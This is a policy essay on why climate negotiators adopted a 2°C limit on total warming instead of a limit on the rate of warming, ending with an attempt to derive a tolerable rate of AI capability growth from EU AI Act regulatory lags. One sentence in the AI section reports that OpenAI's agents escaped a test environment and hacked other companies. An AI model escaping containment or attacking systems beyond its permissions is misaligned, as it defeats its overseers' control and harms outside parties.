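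The evidence that warming has sped up is fairly good, because the acceleration has a known physical cause and most tests on adjusted data show it. The evidence for a rate of 0.35°C per decade or more is much weaker. The dispute makes no difference for the AGGG's limit of 0.1°C per decade, because every estimate is at least about twice as high. It matters a great deal for WBGU's limit of 0.2°C, because the world is almost exactly at that limit if the rate has stayed constant and well over it if the rate has risen.

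*Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) reports that acceleration appears earlier and more clearly in some regions than it does globally, particularly at high latitudes. Boreal forests grow at these latitudes, so a limit on the global rate could be late in signalling danger to some of the ecosystems it is meant to protect.

### Why the rate responds slowly to policy

Carbon dioxide warms the world roughly in proportion to the total amount that people have ever emitted, which is why a level limit converts neatly into a carbon budget. The rate of warming from carbon dioxide is therefore roughly proportional to emissions per year:

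$$\frac{dT}{dt} \approx \kappa E$$

where $E$ is annual emissions and $\kappa$ is about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the value that Forster uses. Emissions in 2025 were about 43 billion tonnes, so carbon dioxide alone adds about 0.19°C per decade. To bring its contribution down to 0.1°C per decade, the world would have to cut emissions by almost half. At 2% a year, the pace that Petschel-Held and colleagues used as an illustration, this would take 33 years. At 4% a year it would take 16.

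Cuts have to be this deep because most of the warming effect of past emissions lasts for centuries. Halving emissions halves only the rate at which people add carbon dioxide to the air, not the amount already there.

The slow warming of the oceans adds a further delay. The Earth now absorbs about 1.25 watts per square metre more than it loses, according to Hausfather, compared with about 0.5 watts in the 2000s. If the concentrations of all greenhouse gases stayed at their current levels, the surface would keep warming until this imbalance closed. If carbon dioxide emissions stopped, the oceans would absorb some of the gas already in the air, which would roughly cancel the delayed warming. Further warming can therefore be stopped despite this inertia, but only if emissions fall close to zero.

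Even a successful policy would take a long time to show up in the temperature record. If governments reduced the rate of warming from 0.27 to 0.17°C per decade, scientists would need about 25 years of data before the change and 25 years after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent noise. Removing the effects of El Niño would shorten the time needed, but scientists disagree about how to remove them.

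### The loss of cooling aerosols

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide as well as carbon dioxide. The sulphur dioxide forms aerosols, tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. These wash out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so when a coal plant closes, its cooling effect disappears almost at once, while the carbon dioxide it has emitted keeps warming the planet.

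Forster identifies falling aerosol emissions as the main reason human-caused warming has sped up since 2000–2009. In the last three years, aerosol emissions have fallen more slowly, which slightly reduced the rate of warming. The total heating effect of human activity, which Foster and Rahmstorf cite from earlier research, grew by 0.4 watts per square metre in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 in 2010–2019, mostly because of falling aerosol emissions.

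The loss of aerosol cooling will cause more warming. According to Forster, long-lived greenhouse gases had warmed the world by 1.63°C by 2025, and other human influences had offset 0.26°C of that. The aerosols' own cooling must be larger, because those other influences include ozone and soot, which warm. If 0.26°C of cooling disappeared over 20 years, it would add 0.13°C per decade, which alone exceeds the AGGG's limit.

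Particles from burning coal cool the climate, so a strict limit on the rate of warming would give governments a reason to keep burning dirty coal, or at least to delay installing filters. That would be a terrible policy, because particle pollution kills millions of people a year. A limit on total warming creates a similar but weaker incentive, since closing a coal plant also prevents decades of carbon dioxide emissions.

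The conflict may be less severe in practice. In 2019 Drew Shindell and Christopher Smith modelled a realistic phase-out of fossil fuels, in which countries replace power stations and vehicles gradually. They found no substantial near-term increase in the rate of warming, and in some cases a lower rate within two decades. The loss of aerosols and the fall in carbon dioxide emissions largely offset each other, and lower methane emissions from coal mines and gas wells slowed the warming further. Earlier studies had found a sharp rise mainly because they assumed all emissions stopped at once.

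### Methane and other short-lived pollutants

The fastest way to slow warming without adding particles to the air is to cut short-lived pollutants that warm the Earth, such as methane, soot and some refrigerants. Methane is the most important of these. It lasts about a decade in the atmosphere, so its concentration starts to fall soon after emissions do. It comes from gas leaks, coal mines, cattle, rice fields and landfills.

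The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2021 that countries could cut human-caused methane emissions by up to 45% within the decade, which would avoid nearly 0.3°C of warming by the 2040s. Ilissa Ocko and colleagues calculated that year that using all available methane measures at once would avoid about 0.25°C by mid-century and slow warming by around 30%. A 30% reduction would lower today's rate from 0.27°C per decade to about 0.19°C, which would just meet WBGU's limit but not the AGGG's.

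Other estimates are smaller. In 2013 Steven Smith and Andrew Mizrahi estimated that strong cuts in methane and soot would reduce warming by about 0.16°C by 2050, with a range of 0.04 to 0.35°C. Soot is a large source of uncertainty because many fires and engines that produce it also release particles that cool the climate.

Cutting methane emissions slows warming only for a few decades. Once emissions settle at a lower level, the concentration settles too, and warming returns to the rate set by carbon dioxide and the other gases, although the world stays cooler than it would have been without the cut.

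The value of cutting methane early depends on whether governments are trying to limit the rate of warming or its eventual level. A tonne of methane traps roughly 80 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and about 28 times as much over 100 years. A government worried about warming in the next few decades has reason to use the higher ratio, but if its concern is peak warming, it has less reason to hurry with methane than with carbon dioxide. No single ratio suits both kinds of limit, and the experts who met in Rotterdam in 1990 argued over how to compare the gases.

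In 2009 Steffen Kallbekken and colleagues proposed limiting the rate of warming alongside cumulative emissions. A cap on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions alone would not control the rate, because it does not limit when countries emit the gas and does not cover methane or soot.

In 2011, Niel Bowerman and colleagues ran a simple climate model with many emissions paths. They found that peak warming from carbon dioxide followed cumulative emissions up to 2200, whereas the fastest rate of warming followed the highest annual emissions. They suggested that policy could use both quantities, with a second limit, on the rate of warming, controlling the highest annual emissions. If emissions grew to 60 billion tonnes a year before falling, for example, carbon dioxide alone would warm the world at about 0.27°C per decade, however quickly countries cut emissions afterwards.

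A limit on the rate of warming is much more practical when expressed as a cap on annual carbon dioxide emissions, because a government can count its emissions every year but would have to wait decades for a reliable temperature trend. But such a cap does not control aerosols, which have caused most of the recent change in the rate.

### Using reflected sunlight to limit the rate

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The usual proposal is for aircraft to spread sulphate particles in the stratosphere, where they last about a year, compared with days in the lower atmosphere. Most studies assumed that governments would use the method to hold temperature constant. They would then have to continue until carbon dioxide concentrations had fallen far enough, which might take many centuries.

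In *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change*, MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith (2014) proposed using solar geoengineering only to slow warming. In a scenario with moderate emissions, they reduced the maximum rate from about 0.3 to 0.1°C per decade, which required geoengineering for 160 years. With higher emissions, geoengineering was needed for nearly twice as long.

A simplified example shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose the world would warm by a further 1.6°C at 0.3°C per decade and then stop, which would take 53 years without geoengineering. Using particles to slow warming to 0.1°C per decade would stretch this to 160 years without changing the final temperature. The particles would have to offset an extra 0.2°C each decade until they offset about 1.1°C. Operators could then slowly reduce them while the temperature continued to rise.

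The operators would also have to decide how much to spray. MacMartin and colleagues showed in a climate model that feedback control, which adjusts the amount in response to the measured temperature, could limit the rate of warming. In the real world, the operators would again have trouble measuring that rate. If they reacted quickly, many of their adjustments would be corrections for El Niño, but if they waited for a clear trend, they could exceed the limit for many years before they noticed.

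In *A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering*, Keith and MacMartin (2015) later suggested offsetting only half of the growth in the human heating effect and eventually reducing the spraying to zero. The Long Now Foundation's (2015) account of a talk by Keith gives an end date of 2200 and a cost of about $1 billion a year. Halving today's rate would still leave about 0.13°C of warming per decade. People also worry that, because the particles cost so little, governments might rely on them and give up on the more expensive work of cutting emissions. A fixed end date is a sensible response, but today's governments cannot ensure that those in power in 2150 will keep to it.

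### The danger of a sudden stop

If spraying stopped abruptly, the particles would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had masked would return. In the example above, the particles mask about 1.1°C of warming at the peak. If two-thirds of that came back within ten years, the world would warm at about 0.7°C per decade, seven times the rate the programme was meant to guarantee.

In 2018, Christopher Trisos and colleagues compared climate velocities under moderate warming with those in simulations in which geoengineering started quickly, ran for fifty years and suddenly ended. While geoengineering was starting up, velocities in the richest land habitats fell towards zero. After it ended, the median velocity on land and in the ocean rose above 10 km per year. This equals 100 km per decade, about six times the faster of the two average range shifts ecologists have measured. In many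 temperate forests and grasslands, temperature and rainfall zones also moved in sharply different directions, so a species could not have followed both.

MacMartin and colleagues reply that a decision to end geoengineering doesn't have to cause rapid warming, because operators could phase it out. Their argument covers a planned ending, but not a war or an economic collapse that makes spraying impossible.

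Andy Parker and Peter Irvine addressed those cases in 2018. They pointed out that the particles already in the stratosphere would leave some months to resume spraying. They argued that the programme should survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if a few powerful countries ran it together and kept spare equipment. This doesn't contradict the paper by Trisos and colleagues, which examined how bad a sudden stop would be rather than how likely it was.

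A rate limiter is safer in one respect than a programme that holds temperature constant while emissions continue, because it allows some of the warming to occur and so masks less of it. For half of the 160 years in the example, it masks less than half of its peak amount. But it would have to run for all 160 years without a break. Even if the chance of a permanent interruption were only 0.1% a year, the chance over the whole period would be about 15%.

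## Why the 2°C limit replaced the rate limit

Most of the research on measuring and controlling the rate of warming appeared after governments had chosen other targets. In 1992 they adopted a treaty that aims to stabilise the concentration of greenhouse gases, and between 1996 and 2010 they settled on a limit of 2°C for total warming. The rate limit disappeared in stages, and at several of them negotiators kept the concern about the speed of warming without a numerical limit.

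### The wording of Article 2

The IPCC's working group on response strategies had the first chance to turn the AGGG's rate limit into official advice. The United States chaired the group, which reported in June 1990. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, it suggested a climate convention modeled on the 1985 ozone treaty and asked whether the convention should set goals for greenhouse gas emissions or concentrations. The group did not endorse tolerable rates of warming as a basis for a target. Oppenheimer and Petsonk cite an earlier history by Haas and McCabe for this and give no reason for the group's decision.

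The United States already had a policy on greenhouse gas concentrations. The Global Climate Protection Act of 1987 called for slowing their growth in the near term and stabilising or reducing them in the long term. The act thus addressed the rate and level of concentrations rather than of warming.

In November 1990, delegates to the Second World Climate Conference declared that the ultimate global objective should be to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. The Austrian delegation introduced this language. Austria had taken part in the ozone negotiations, and its delegates were determined not to repeat the mistake of those agreements, which lacked a measurable long-term goal for the atmosphere that could have constrained later bargaining over interim targets. The Dutch, who had promoted "tolerable limits" at Noordwijk,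 also played a vital part, but moved more slowly because they had to coordinate their position with other European governments.

When the treaty negotiations began in 1991, Austria proposed stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would minimise risks to ecosystems and ensure sustainable development. The proposal did not mention speed. The negotiators combined it with wording from Noordwijk and Geneva. The resulting Article 2 sets a level of concentrations as the objective and mentions speed only in the condition that countries reach that level "within a time frame sufficient to allow ecosystems to adapt naturally".

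Oppenheimer and Petsonk read the words about a time frame as a separate principle, that the climate should change slowly. A former US negotiator told them that people who wanted to define danger in purely economic terms had "lost" when the drafters put in the language about ecosystems instead of a requirement to calculate costs, including the costs of adaptation. But the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky thought the article was neutral between preventing climate change and adapting to it, since a change that people can adapt to might count as harmless.

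According to *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), whose author was in the room in New York for most of the drafting, the drafters "carefully did not focus diplomats on a single number or metric". They set no figure for either the level or the speed, but they did name the quantity to be used for the level, so later negotiators only had to agree on a figure in parts per million. They named neither a quantity nor a unit for the speed.

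In *Climate Change 2007*, the IPCC acknowledged that determining what is dangerous would involve both "levels and rates of climate change". But its examples of how to define a limit included concentrations, global mean temperature, sea-level rise and ocean acidification, and not the rate of warming.

### Where 2°C came from

The American economist William Nordhaus suggested the figure in the 1970s. He thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to keep the climate within its normal long-term range, and wrote that warming of 2 or 3°C above the temperature of the time would take it outside anything seen for several hundred thousand years. Carlo Jaeger and Julia Jaeger (2010), in *Three views of two degrees*, call this a marginal remark, which Nordhaus did not support with data or references. (Neither of them is the Jaeger who edited the Bellagio report.)

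Nordhaus called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not certain he had even judged correctly whether carbon dioxide should rise or fall. In 2010 he told Carlo Jaeger that he had forgotten the suggestion. By then the optimal path in his economic models led to about 3.5°C of warming.

Randalls (2010), in *History of the 2°C climate target*, traces the target to rules of thumb that scientists and economists developed from the 1970s onwards, such as studying what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, point out that 2°C lay within the range of estimates for the resulting warming and close to the best guess. People who worked on climate policy therefore often came across figures near 2°C before anyone had shown that it marked a danger.

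Historians disagree about when experts first proposed 2°C as a limit. Cointe and colleagues, following Randalls, date the proposal to the 1987 Bellagio meeting. Oppenheimer and Petsonk date it later, and they are probably right, since Oppenheimer was at Bellagio and the 1990 Stockholm volume is consistent with their account.

*A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2016) states that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target. Knutti and colleagues found little evidence of a single threshold for the whole planet. Damage probably rises steeply with warming; the number of very hot days, for example, increases about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. But a steep rise doesn't determine where to set a limit, and they regard 2°C as a compromise between what policymakers thought achievable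 and what policymakers thought tolerable.

The weak derivation of the 0.1°C per decade limit can't explain why governments chose 2°C instead, because the 2°C limit had no firm scientific basis either. The rate limit also had the clearer mechanism: forests might not keep up with a rapidly changing climate.

### How governments adopted 2°C and 1.5°C

In June 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union agreed that global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level. They cited the serious risk of the expected warming and "particularly the very high rate of change", but they limited the total warming rather than its rate.

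DeSmog credits WBGU, and especially its member Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, with persuading Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, of the 2°C limit. Jaeger and Jaeger agree, partly from inside knowledge. Carlo Jaeger worked at the Potsdam institute that Schellnhuber directed, and Schellnhuber told him the figure was his own idea. In 1995 WBGU had recommended limiting warming to 2°C in total and 0.2°C per decade. If the ministers were following its advice, they adopted the limit on total warming and used the concern behind the rate limit to argue for it.

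They may have thought a separate rate limit was unnecessary. O'Neill and Oppenheimer's later calculations support this view for WBGU's figure, but not for the AGGG's.

The ministers also concluded that carbon dioxide should stay below 550 parts per million. Under the IPCC's 1990 best estimate of climate sensitivity, that concentration would eventually warm the world by about 2.4°C, which exceeds their 2°C limit. By the late 2000s, according to Cointe and colleagues, negotiators had kept the 2°C limit but usually associated it with 450 parts per million.

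For several years after 1996, most governments paid little attention to 2°C. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission cuts for industrialised countries up to 2012, based mainly on what seemed feasible. The climate scientist Piers Forster told DeSmog that international policy concentrated on carbon dioxide levels until the early 2000s. These levels had been studied more, the convention was based on them, and scientists could estimate them for a given emissions path with more certainty than they could estimate warming.

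The European Union proposed 2°C again in 2005. According to Carbon Brief, US diplomats at the 2008 G8 summit removed references to it from a draft by Merkel, by then chancellor. A year later the G8 accepted it, as did the Major Economies Forum, which included China, India and Brazil. The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, although scientists had never collectively recommended that figure. The accord was not legally binding, and governments formally adopted the goal at Cancún in 2010.

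The lower limit of 1.5°C came from countries that expected to suffer most from warming. At a conference in Poznań in December 2008, small island states and the least developed countries asked for 1.5°C and a concentration of at most 350 parts per million. More than 100 developing countries supported 1.5°C by the time of the Copenhagen conference, where Tuvalu halted the negotiations several times over it. The Copenhagen Accord did not adopt 1.5°C as a goal, but these countries secured a review. The experts in the review, which ran from 2013 to 2015, found the science on 1.5°C "less robust" but advised governments to push the limit as low as possible. In the Paris Agreement, governments strengthened the 2°C goal to "well below 2°C" and promised to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C.

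### The loss of the AGGG

The AGGG was in a weak position to defend its proposal. Agrawala quotes an observer who likened its six members to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations that had set it up. The members had no duty to report to those organisations' governing bodies or to national governments. Officials at the US Department of Energy had already objected to the 1985 Villach report because government officials had not prepared it.

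The IPCC could not take over as the limit's advocate because governments approve its summaries line by line and its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. The World Meteorological Organization's executive council asked for an intergovernmental body in June 1987, five months before the Bellagio workshop, so governments can't have created the IPCC to get rid of numbers like 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala finds that the White House wanted to delay action by studying the problem further. That wish may have made it less receptive to any limit, but can't have been a reaction to this one.

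The experts who proposed the rate limit had also proposed 2°C, and the IPCC recommended neither. The AGGG's disappearance left both limits without an official advocate in 1990, so it doesn't explain why only 2°C gained new ones. Even WBGU, which did most to revive 2°C, was promoting a rate limit at the same time.

### Limits that were already out of reach

The IPCC's 1990 projections gave governments reason to expect that warming would immediately exceed 0.1°C per decade, and governments are unlikely to adopt a limit they expect to break right away. Frank Rijsberman remarked that 1°C was probably unavoidable, but he was referring to total warming, so it is only an inference that the same concern discouraged governments from adopting the rate limit.

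The table compares the two rate limits with four others from the same debate.

| Limit | Proposed | Room left at the time | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C per decade | Bellagio, 1987 | None under projected warming | In no climate treaty |
| 1°C in total | AGGG's experts, 1990 | Almost none, counting warming still to come | Governments chose 2°C |
| 2°C in total | AGGG's experts, 1990 | Several decades of warming | EU 1996, Cancún 2010, strengthened in Paris 2015 |
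| 0.2°C per decade | WBGU, 1995 | Little or none under projected warming | In no climate treaty |
| 550 parts per million | EU ministers, 1996 | About 190 parts per million | Negotiators moved to 450, then dropped concentrations |
| 1.5°C in total | Island states and least developed countries, 2008 | More than half a degree | Paris, 2015 |

The strictest limits did badly, as one would expect, but so did 550 parts per million, which left considerable room for emissions. Being hard to meet is not enough to rule a limit out, since governments adopted 1.5°C when Knutti and colleagues thought the world was unlikely to meet it without temporarily exceeding it.

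How soon each limit could be breached may matter more. A rate limit would have applied to the decade the ministers were in. By WBGU's count, the world in 1996 still had about 1.3°C to go before it reached 2°C. At 0.2 to 0.3°C per decade, that would happen between about 2040 and 2060, when few of the ministers would still be in politics.

The Copenhagen negotiations support this explanation. Before the conference, negotiators had discussed 2°C as part of a package that also included a target for greenhouse gas concentration, a year for emissions to peak, and percentage emission cuts by 2020 and 2050. They could agree only on the temperature, which Cointe and colleagues describe as "the vaguest and the least directly binding" of the options.

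A rate limit should be easier to meet again after a breach, because warming only has to slow down, whereas returning below 2°C requires cooling the world, probably by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Jaeger and Jaeger argue that the likelihood of passing 2°C is no reason to reject the limit, just as the possibility of speeding is no reason to reject a speed limit. Their reasoning applies at least as well to a limit on the rate of warming.

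### Measurement and control

Knutti and colleagues think a good climate target must relate clearly to what people want to achieve, and that scientists must be able to observe it accurately and understand how people affect it. They reject limits on short-term rates because natural variability affects those rates too much. They add that limits on longer trends have received little attention, "maybe unjustifiably so".

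Paglia and Isberg describe how three institutions, two American and one British, began to keep continuous records of global mean temperature in the 1980s, which gave governments a benchmark for their policies. These records also show the rate of warming, although less exactly, so their timing alone does not seem to explain why governments chose to limit total warming instead. Nor do the records settle what "pre-industrial" means, although the 2°C limit is measured from that baseline. When governments met to approve the IPCC's fifth assessment report, published in 2013 and 2014, some delegations disputed the use of the word for 1850–1900, and the IPCC deleted it from that passage about three years after the 2°C goal had become official.

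In 2009, negotiators preferred a temperature limit to a concentration limit, which is better evidence that governments did not choose whatever they could measure best. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air very accurately, and its concentration fluctuates little compared with its trend. Oppenheimer and Petsonk add that concentrations change before temperature does, so they give earlier warning. Cointe and colleagues think the temperature limit's imprecision helped, because it left countries more freedom in sharing out emissions.

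Governments have little short-term control over either the rate of warming or the total, because both respond slowly to policy. This delay matters less when the limit is decades away, which gives governments a practical reason to prefer a limit on total warming. However, Oppenheimer and Petsonk interviewed several people involved in the negotiations and do not report that anyone rejected a rate limit because it was hard to measure or control.

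### One simple number

Thomas Stocker, then co-chair of the IPCC's working group on climate science, told Carbon Brief that 2°C was powerful because it was "pragmatic, simple and straightforward to understand and communicate". Jaeger and Jaeger develop this idea into a theory that treats 2°C as what game theorists call a focal point, a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. For example, if a dozen strangers had to meet in Paris without agreeing on a place, many would go to the Eiffel Tower because it is the most obvious place, even if it isn't the best one.

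In their view, 2°C is a much better focal point than 1.5°C, or than "a combination with temperature increase per decade". This is the most direct statement of why 2°C replaced the rate limit. The argument has some force against WBGU's pair of guardrails, because people had to remember two numbers and the relation between them. It is less convincing against the AGGG's original proposal, because a tenth of a degree per decade is a single round number and hardly harder to explain than 2°C above an uncertain baseline.

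Jaeger and Jaeger also wrote after the 2°C limit had prevailed, and they concede that 3°C, or 2 degrees Fahrenheit, might have worked as well. Their theory explains why people keep a number once they have agreed on it much better than it explains why they chose that number. Five years later, governments added 1.5°C to the goal, so they were willing to accept two numbers when enough countries wanted the second.

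### The carbon budget

Around 2009, climate scientists established that peak warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total amount people emit, and very little on when they emit it. Any limit on total warming therefore implies a carbon budget, the total that people can emit while staying below the limit. At the ratio of warming to emissions used in Forster's 2026 assessment, each further tenth of a degree corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five years of emissions at the 2025 rate. WBGU's short paper *Climate Change* cites WBGU's 2009 special report, *The budget approach*, for the reasons to stay below 2°C.

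A limit on the rate of warming can be converted into a cap on annual emissions as easily as the 2°C limit can be converted into a budget for total emissions. But the cap would apply immediately, whereas a budget lets governments decide when to make the cuts.

The annual cap also has no end point, so it does not require emissions to eventually fall to almost zero, as a limit on total warming does. In June 2015 G7 leaders called for full decarbonisation during the century, which Knutti and colleagues describe as a trivial consequence of the 2°C target from a geophysical perspective.

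The finding came thirteen years after the European decision of 1996, so it cannot explain that decision. The model behind WBGU's window already implied a fixed total of carbon for 2°C, but the ministers expressed their limit on greenhouse gases as a concentration, in parts per million. The carbon budget helps to explain why the 2°C limit lasted, because it gave the limit a simple link to emissions at about the time governments were dropping the older link through concentrations.

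### A limit without a constituency

The success of 1.5°C suggests that the rate limit also failed because it lacked similar political support. Island governments campaigned persistently for 1.5°C for seven years and commissioned research to support it. Much of the research came after this political demand. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, a climate scientist who later worked on the difference between 1.5 and 2°C, told DeSmog that scientists had said little about 1.5°C before Paris, which he called "a big oversight".

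The rate limit may have lost support because it mainly protected forests, which had no delegations to argue for it. The Dutch government came closest to sponsoring it, but its proposal at Noordwijk was to stabilise concentrations within tolerable limits. People who wanted to protect ecosystems could support that proposal, and later the 2°C limit, without insisting on a numerical limit for the rate of warming. No one involved gives this explanation in the accounts quoted here, and it is hard to test, but it fits the cases of 0.1°C per decade and 1.5°C better than an explanation based on the quality of the science behind each.

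The convention is probably the main reason that a limit on the level of warming was chosen over a limit on its rate. Article 2 had made a stable greenhouse gas concentration the objective, and each concentration corresponds roughly to an eventual temperature, so a limit on total warming was easy to adopt next. A limit on the rate needed a separate argument and would have applied at once. The 2°C limit was then hard to replace because of its simplicity and the carbon budget. The order of events is well documented, but there is little evidence about motives, so the weight given to each cause remains a judgement.

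### A speed limit that doesn't limit speed

Carbon Brief, in its history of the 2°C target, calls it "climate change's speed limit". UK Met Office scientist Richard Betts, Knutti and colleagues, and Jaeger and Jaeger make the same comparison. They mean that the danger on a road varies with the driver, the car and the weather, but a single round number chosen by judgement is more workable than a separate limit for everyone. Jaeger and Jaeger say many European cities chose 50 km per hour rather than 47 or 53 because 50 is a focal point.

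The comparison with a speed limit is a good defence of round numbers, but 2°C limits the total amount of warming. The AGGG had proposed a limit on the rate of warming, 0.1°C per decade. Anyone who accepts a somewhat arbitrary limit of 50 km per hour or 2°C can't dismiss that rate merely because 0.09 or 0.11 would have served as well.

Knutti and colleagues note that a long-term temperature target does not capture the rate of change, ocean acidification or the planet's total heat uptake. They add that minimising the rate would also favour rapid emission cuts. A carbon budget treats a tonne emitted this year and a tonne emitted in 2050 as equivalent, which makes it easy to use but gives no reason to consider how fast warming occurs. Engineers and foresters can still face different climates in thirty years under two emission paths with the same budget.

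Article 2 still doesn't specify a maximum rate of warming, but scientists continue to propose limits. In 2026, van Westen and colleagues proposed a warming-rate threshold meant to protect the Atlantic overturning circulation rather than forests.

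## Deriving a tolerable rate of AI capability growth by the same steps

The AGGG wanted the climate to change slowly enough for forests to keep up. Some AI developers now make a similar argument about society. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

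Deriving a tolerable rate of AI capability growth would take four steps, much like those used for climate warming. Someone would have to measure how quickly institutions respond to new technology, convert that speed into a rate of AI progress, decide which institutions must keep up, and express the result as a single figure for AI as a whole.

### A limit modelled on the 2°C target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed a rate limit for AI modeled on climate policy. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) The proposal would keep growth in the computation used for the largest training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. That limit is equivalent to 58% a year, or a hundredfold per decade. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so the limit, like 0.1°C per decade, was already out of reach when it was proposed.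 OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and under the limit could not have released it until March 2029.

Nardo had the 2°C climate limit in mind. One reader objected that climate targets don't specify a fixed temperature increase per decade. This is true of the treaties, but the AGGG did set a limit per decade, so its limit is the closer precedent. Nardo deliberately gave no "specific justification" for 0.2, so that people with different reasons could all support it.

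*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* does contain an estimate of adaptation speed, though. Nardo thought the economy and society needed 5 to 10 years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. Over that time, the limit lets training runs grow by a factor of 10 to 100. The limit would match the estimate if a 10- to 100-fold increase in computation produced a shock of that size, but Nardo doesn't convert shock size into computation, which is the hardest part of the derivation.

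### A worked example from the EU

Institutional lag, the time between a change in technology and a working response by law or regulators, can take the place of migration speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in April 2021. According to the Commission, its powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2026, a lag of about 5.3 years.

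For the pace of AI, one candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many tests. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace the index rises by about 74 points in one lag of 5.3 years. (It probably rose by only 50 to 60 points while the EU was working on the AI Act, because progress was slower before 2024. The higher figure is for the next law, if that takes as long.)

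The conversion factor is the distance AI can advance before rules written for earlier models stop working. If that distance is $m$ points and the lag is $\tau$ years, the tolerable rate is

$$r = \frac{m}{\tau}$$

This has the same form as the climate formula, which multiplies migration speed by the temperature gradient. Here $1/\tau$ is the speed, in responses per year, and $m$ is the number of points each response covers.

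The tolerable rate is 3.8 points a year if rules stay adequate across a 20-point rise in capability, and 7.5 points a year if they stay adequate across a 40-point rise. The recent pace is nearly four times the first rate and almost twice the second.

Both 20 and 40 are assumptions. Twenty points is the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025). Forty is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Choosing a value near 40 therefore implies that rules written with GPT-4 in mind would still suit Claude Fable 5, and anyone who rejects that would need a lower value.

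Nobody has measured $m$ and, unlike with the temperature gradient, it isn't clear how anyone would. One could try to record how far the index rose before regulators found a gap in a law. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation after manipulated sexual images appeared on the social network X. The EU has since amended the Act to address this harm. The record score rose by about 25 points between those two dates, but Epoch's index rates language models, not image generators, so the rise has little to do with the harm. Officials, companies and victims may also disagree about when a rule has failed. The value of $m$ therefore includes a judgement about how much harm to accept, which the climate derivation could leave to a later step.

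The formula also overstates the tolerable rate in one respect, because a law must keep working until its successor takes effect. If legislators start on the next law only when the last one takes effect, each law must cover two lags, and the tolerable rates fall by half, to 1.9 and 3.8 points a year. If they start a new law every year, each must cover 6.3 years, and the rates are 3.2 and 6.3 points a year.

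### Whose lag counts

The EU alone has several different regulatory lags. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until a year later (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will take longer. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Starting in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit material.

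The starting date also matters. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added those rules during the negotiations, so one could reasonably start counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Response | Lag (years) | Tolerable rate if rules last 20 points | Tolerable rate if rules last 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on generating non-consensual sexual material, from proposal of the package | About 1 | About 20 | About 40 |
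| General-purpose models, from GPT-4 to enforcement | 3.4 | 5.9 | 12 |
| General-purpose models, from proposal to duties | 4.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| General-purpose models, from proposal to enforcement | 5.3 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| High-risk systems, from proposal | 6.6 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, from proposal | 7.3 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The highest rate in the table is about fifteen times the lowest, although every row concerns the same legislature. An average rate would be too strict for a narrow ban and too lax for the rules on products, much as a limit based on the average tree species would leave the slowest species behind.

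Observed lags have the same weakness as speeds inferred from pollen, which may show only how fast the climate was changing at the time. The EU's lag includes a full year in which companies had duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Legislators chose that year, and the Commission used it for talks with the companies. Without it the lag would have been 4.3 years. The delay to the high-risk rules looks more like a real limit on speed, because the Commission tied its proposal for a delay to whether technical standards and testing bodies were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

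A lag can also be longer than the dates suggest. Lawfare cites a report by Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was on course to have too little staff and money to enforce the law. If so, the response was not fully working in August 2026.

The most serious omission is institutions that have not responded at all, since they have no lag to measure. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on widely supported measures such as transparency and auditing. A survey of completed laws leaves such cases out, so it makes institutions look faster than they are.

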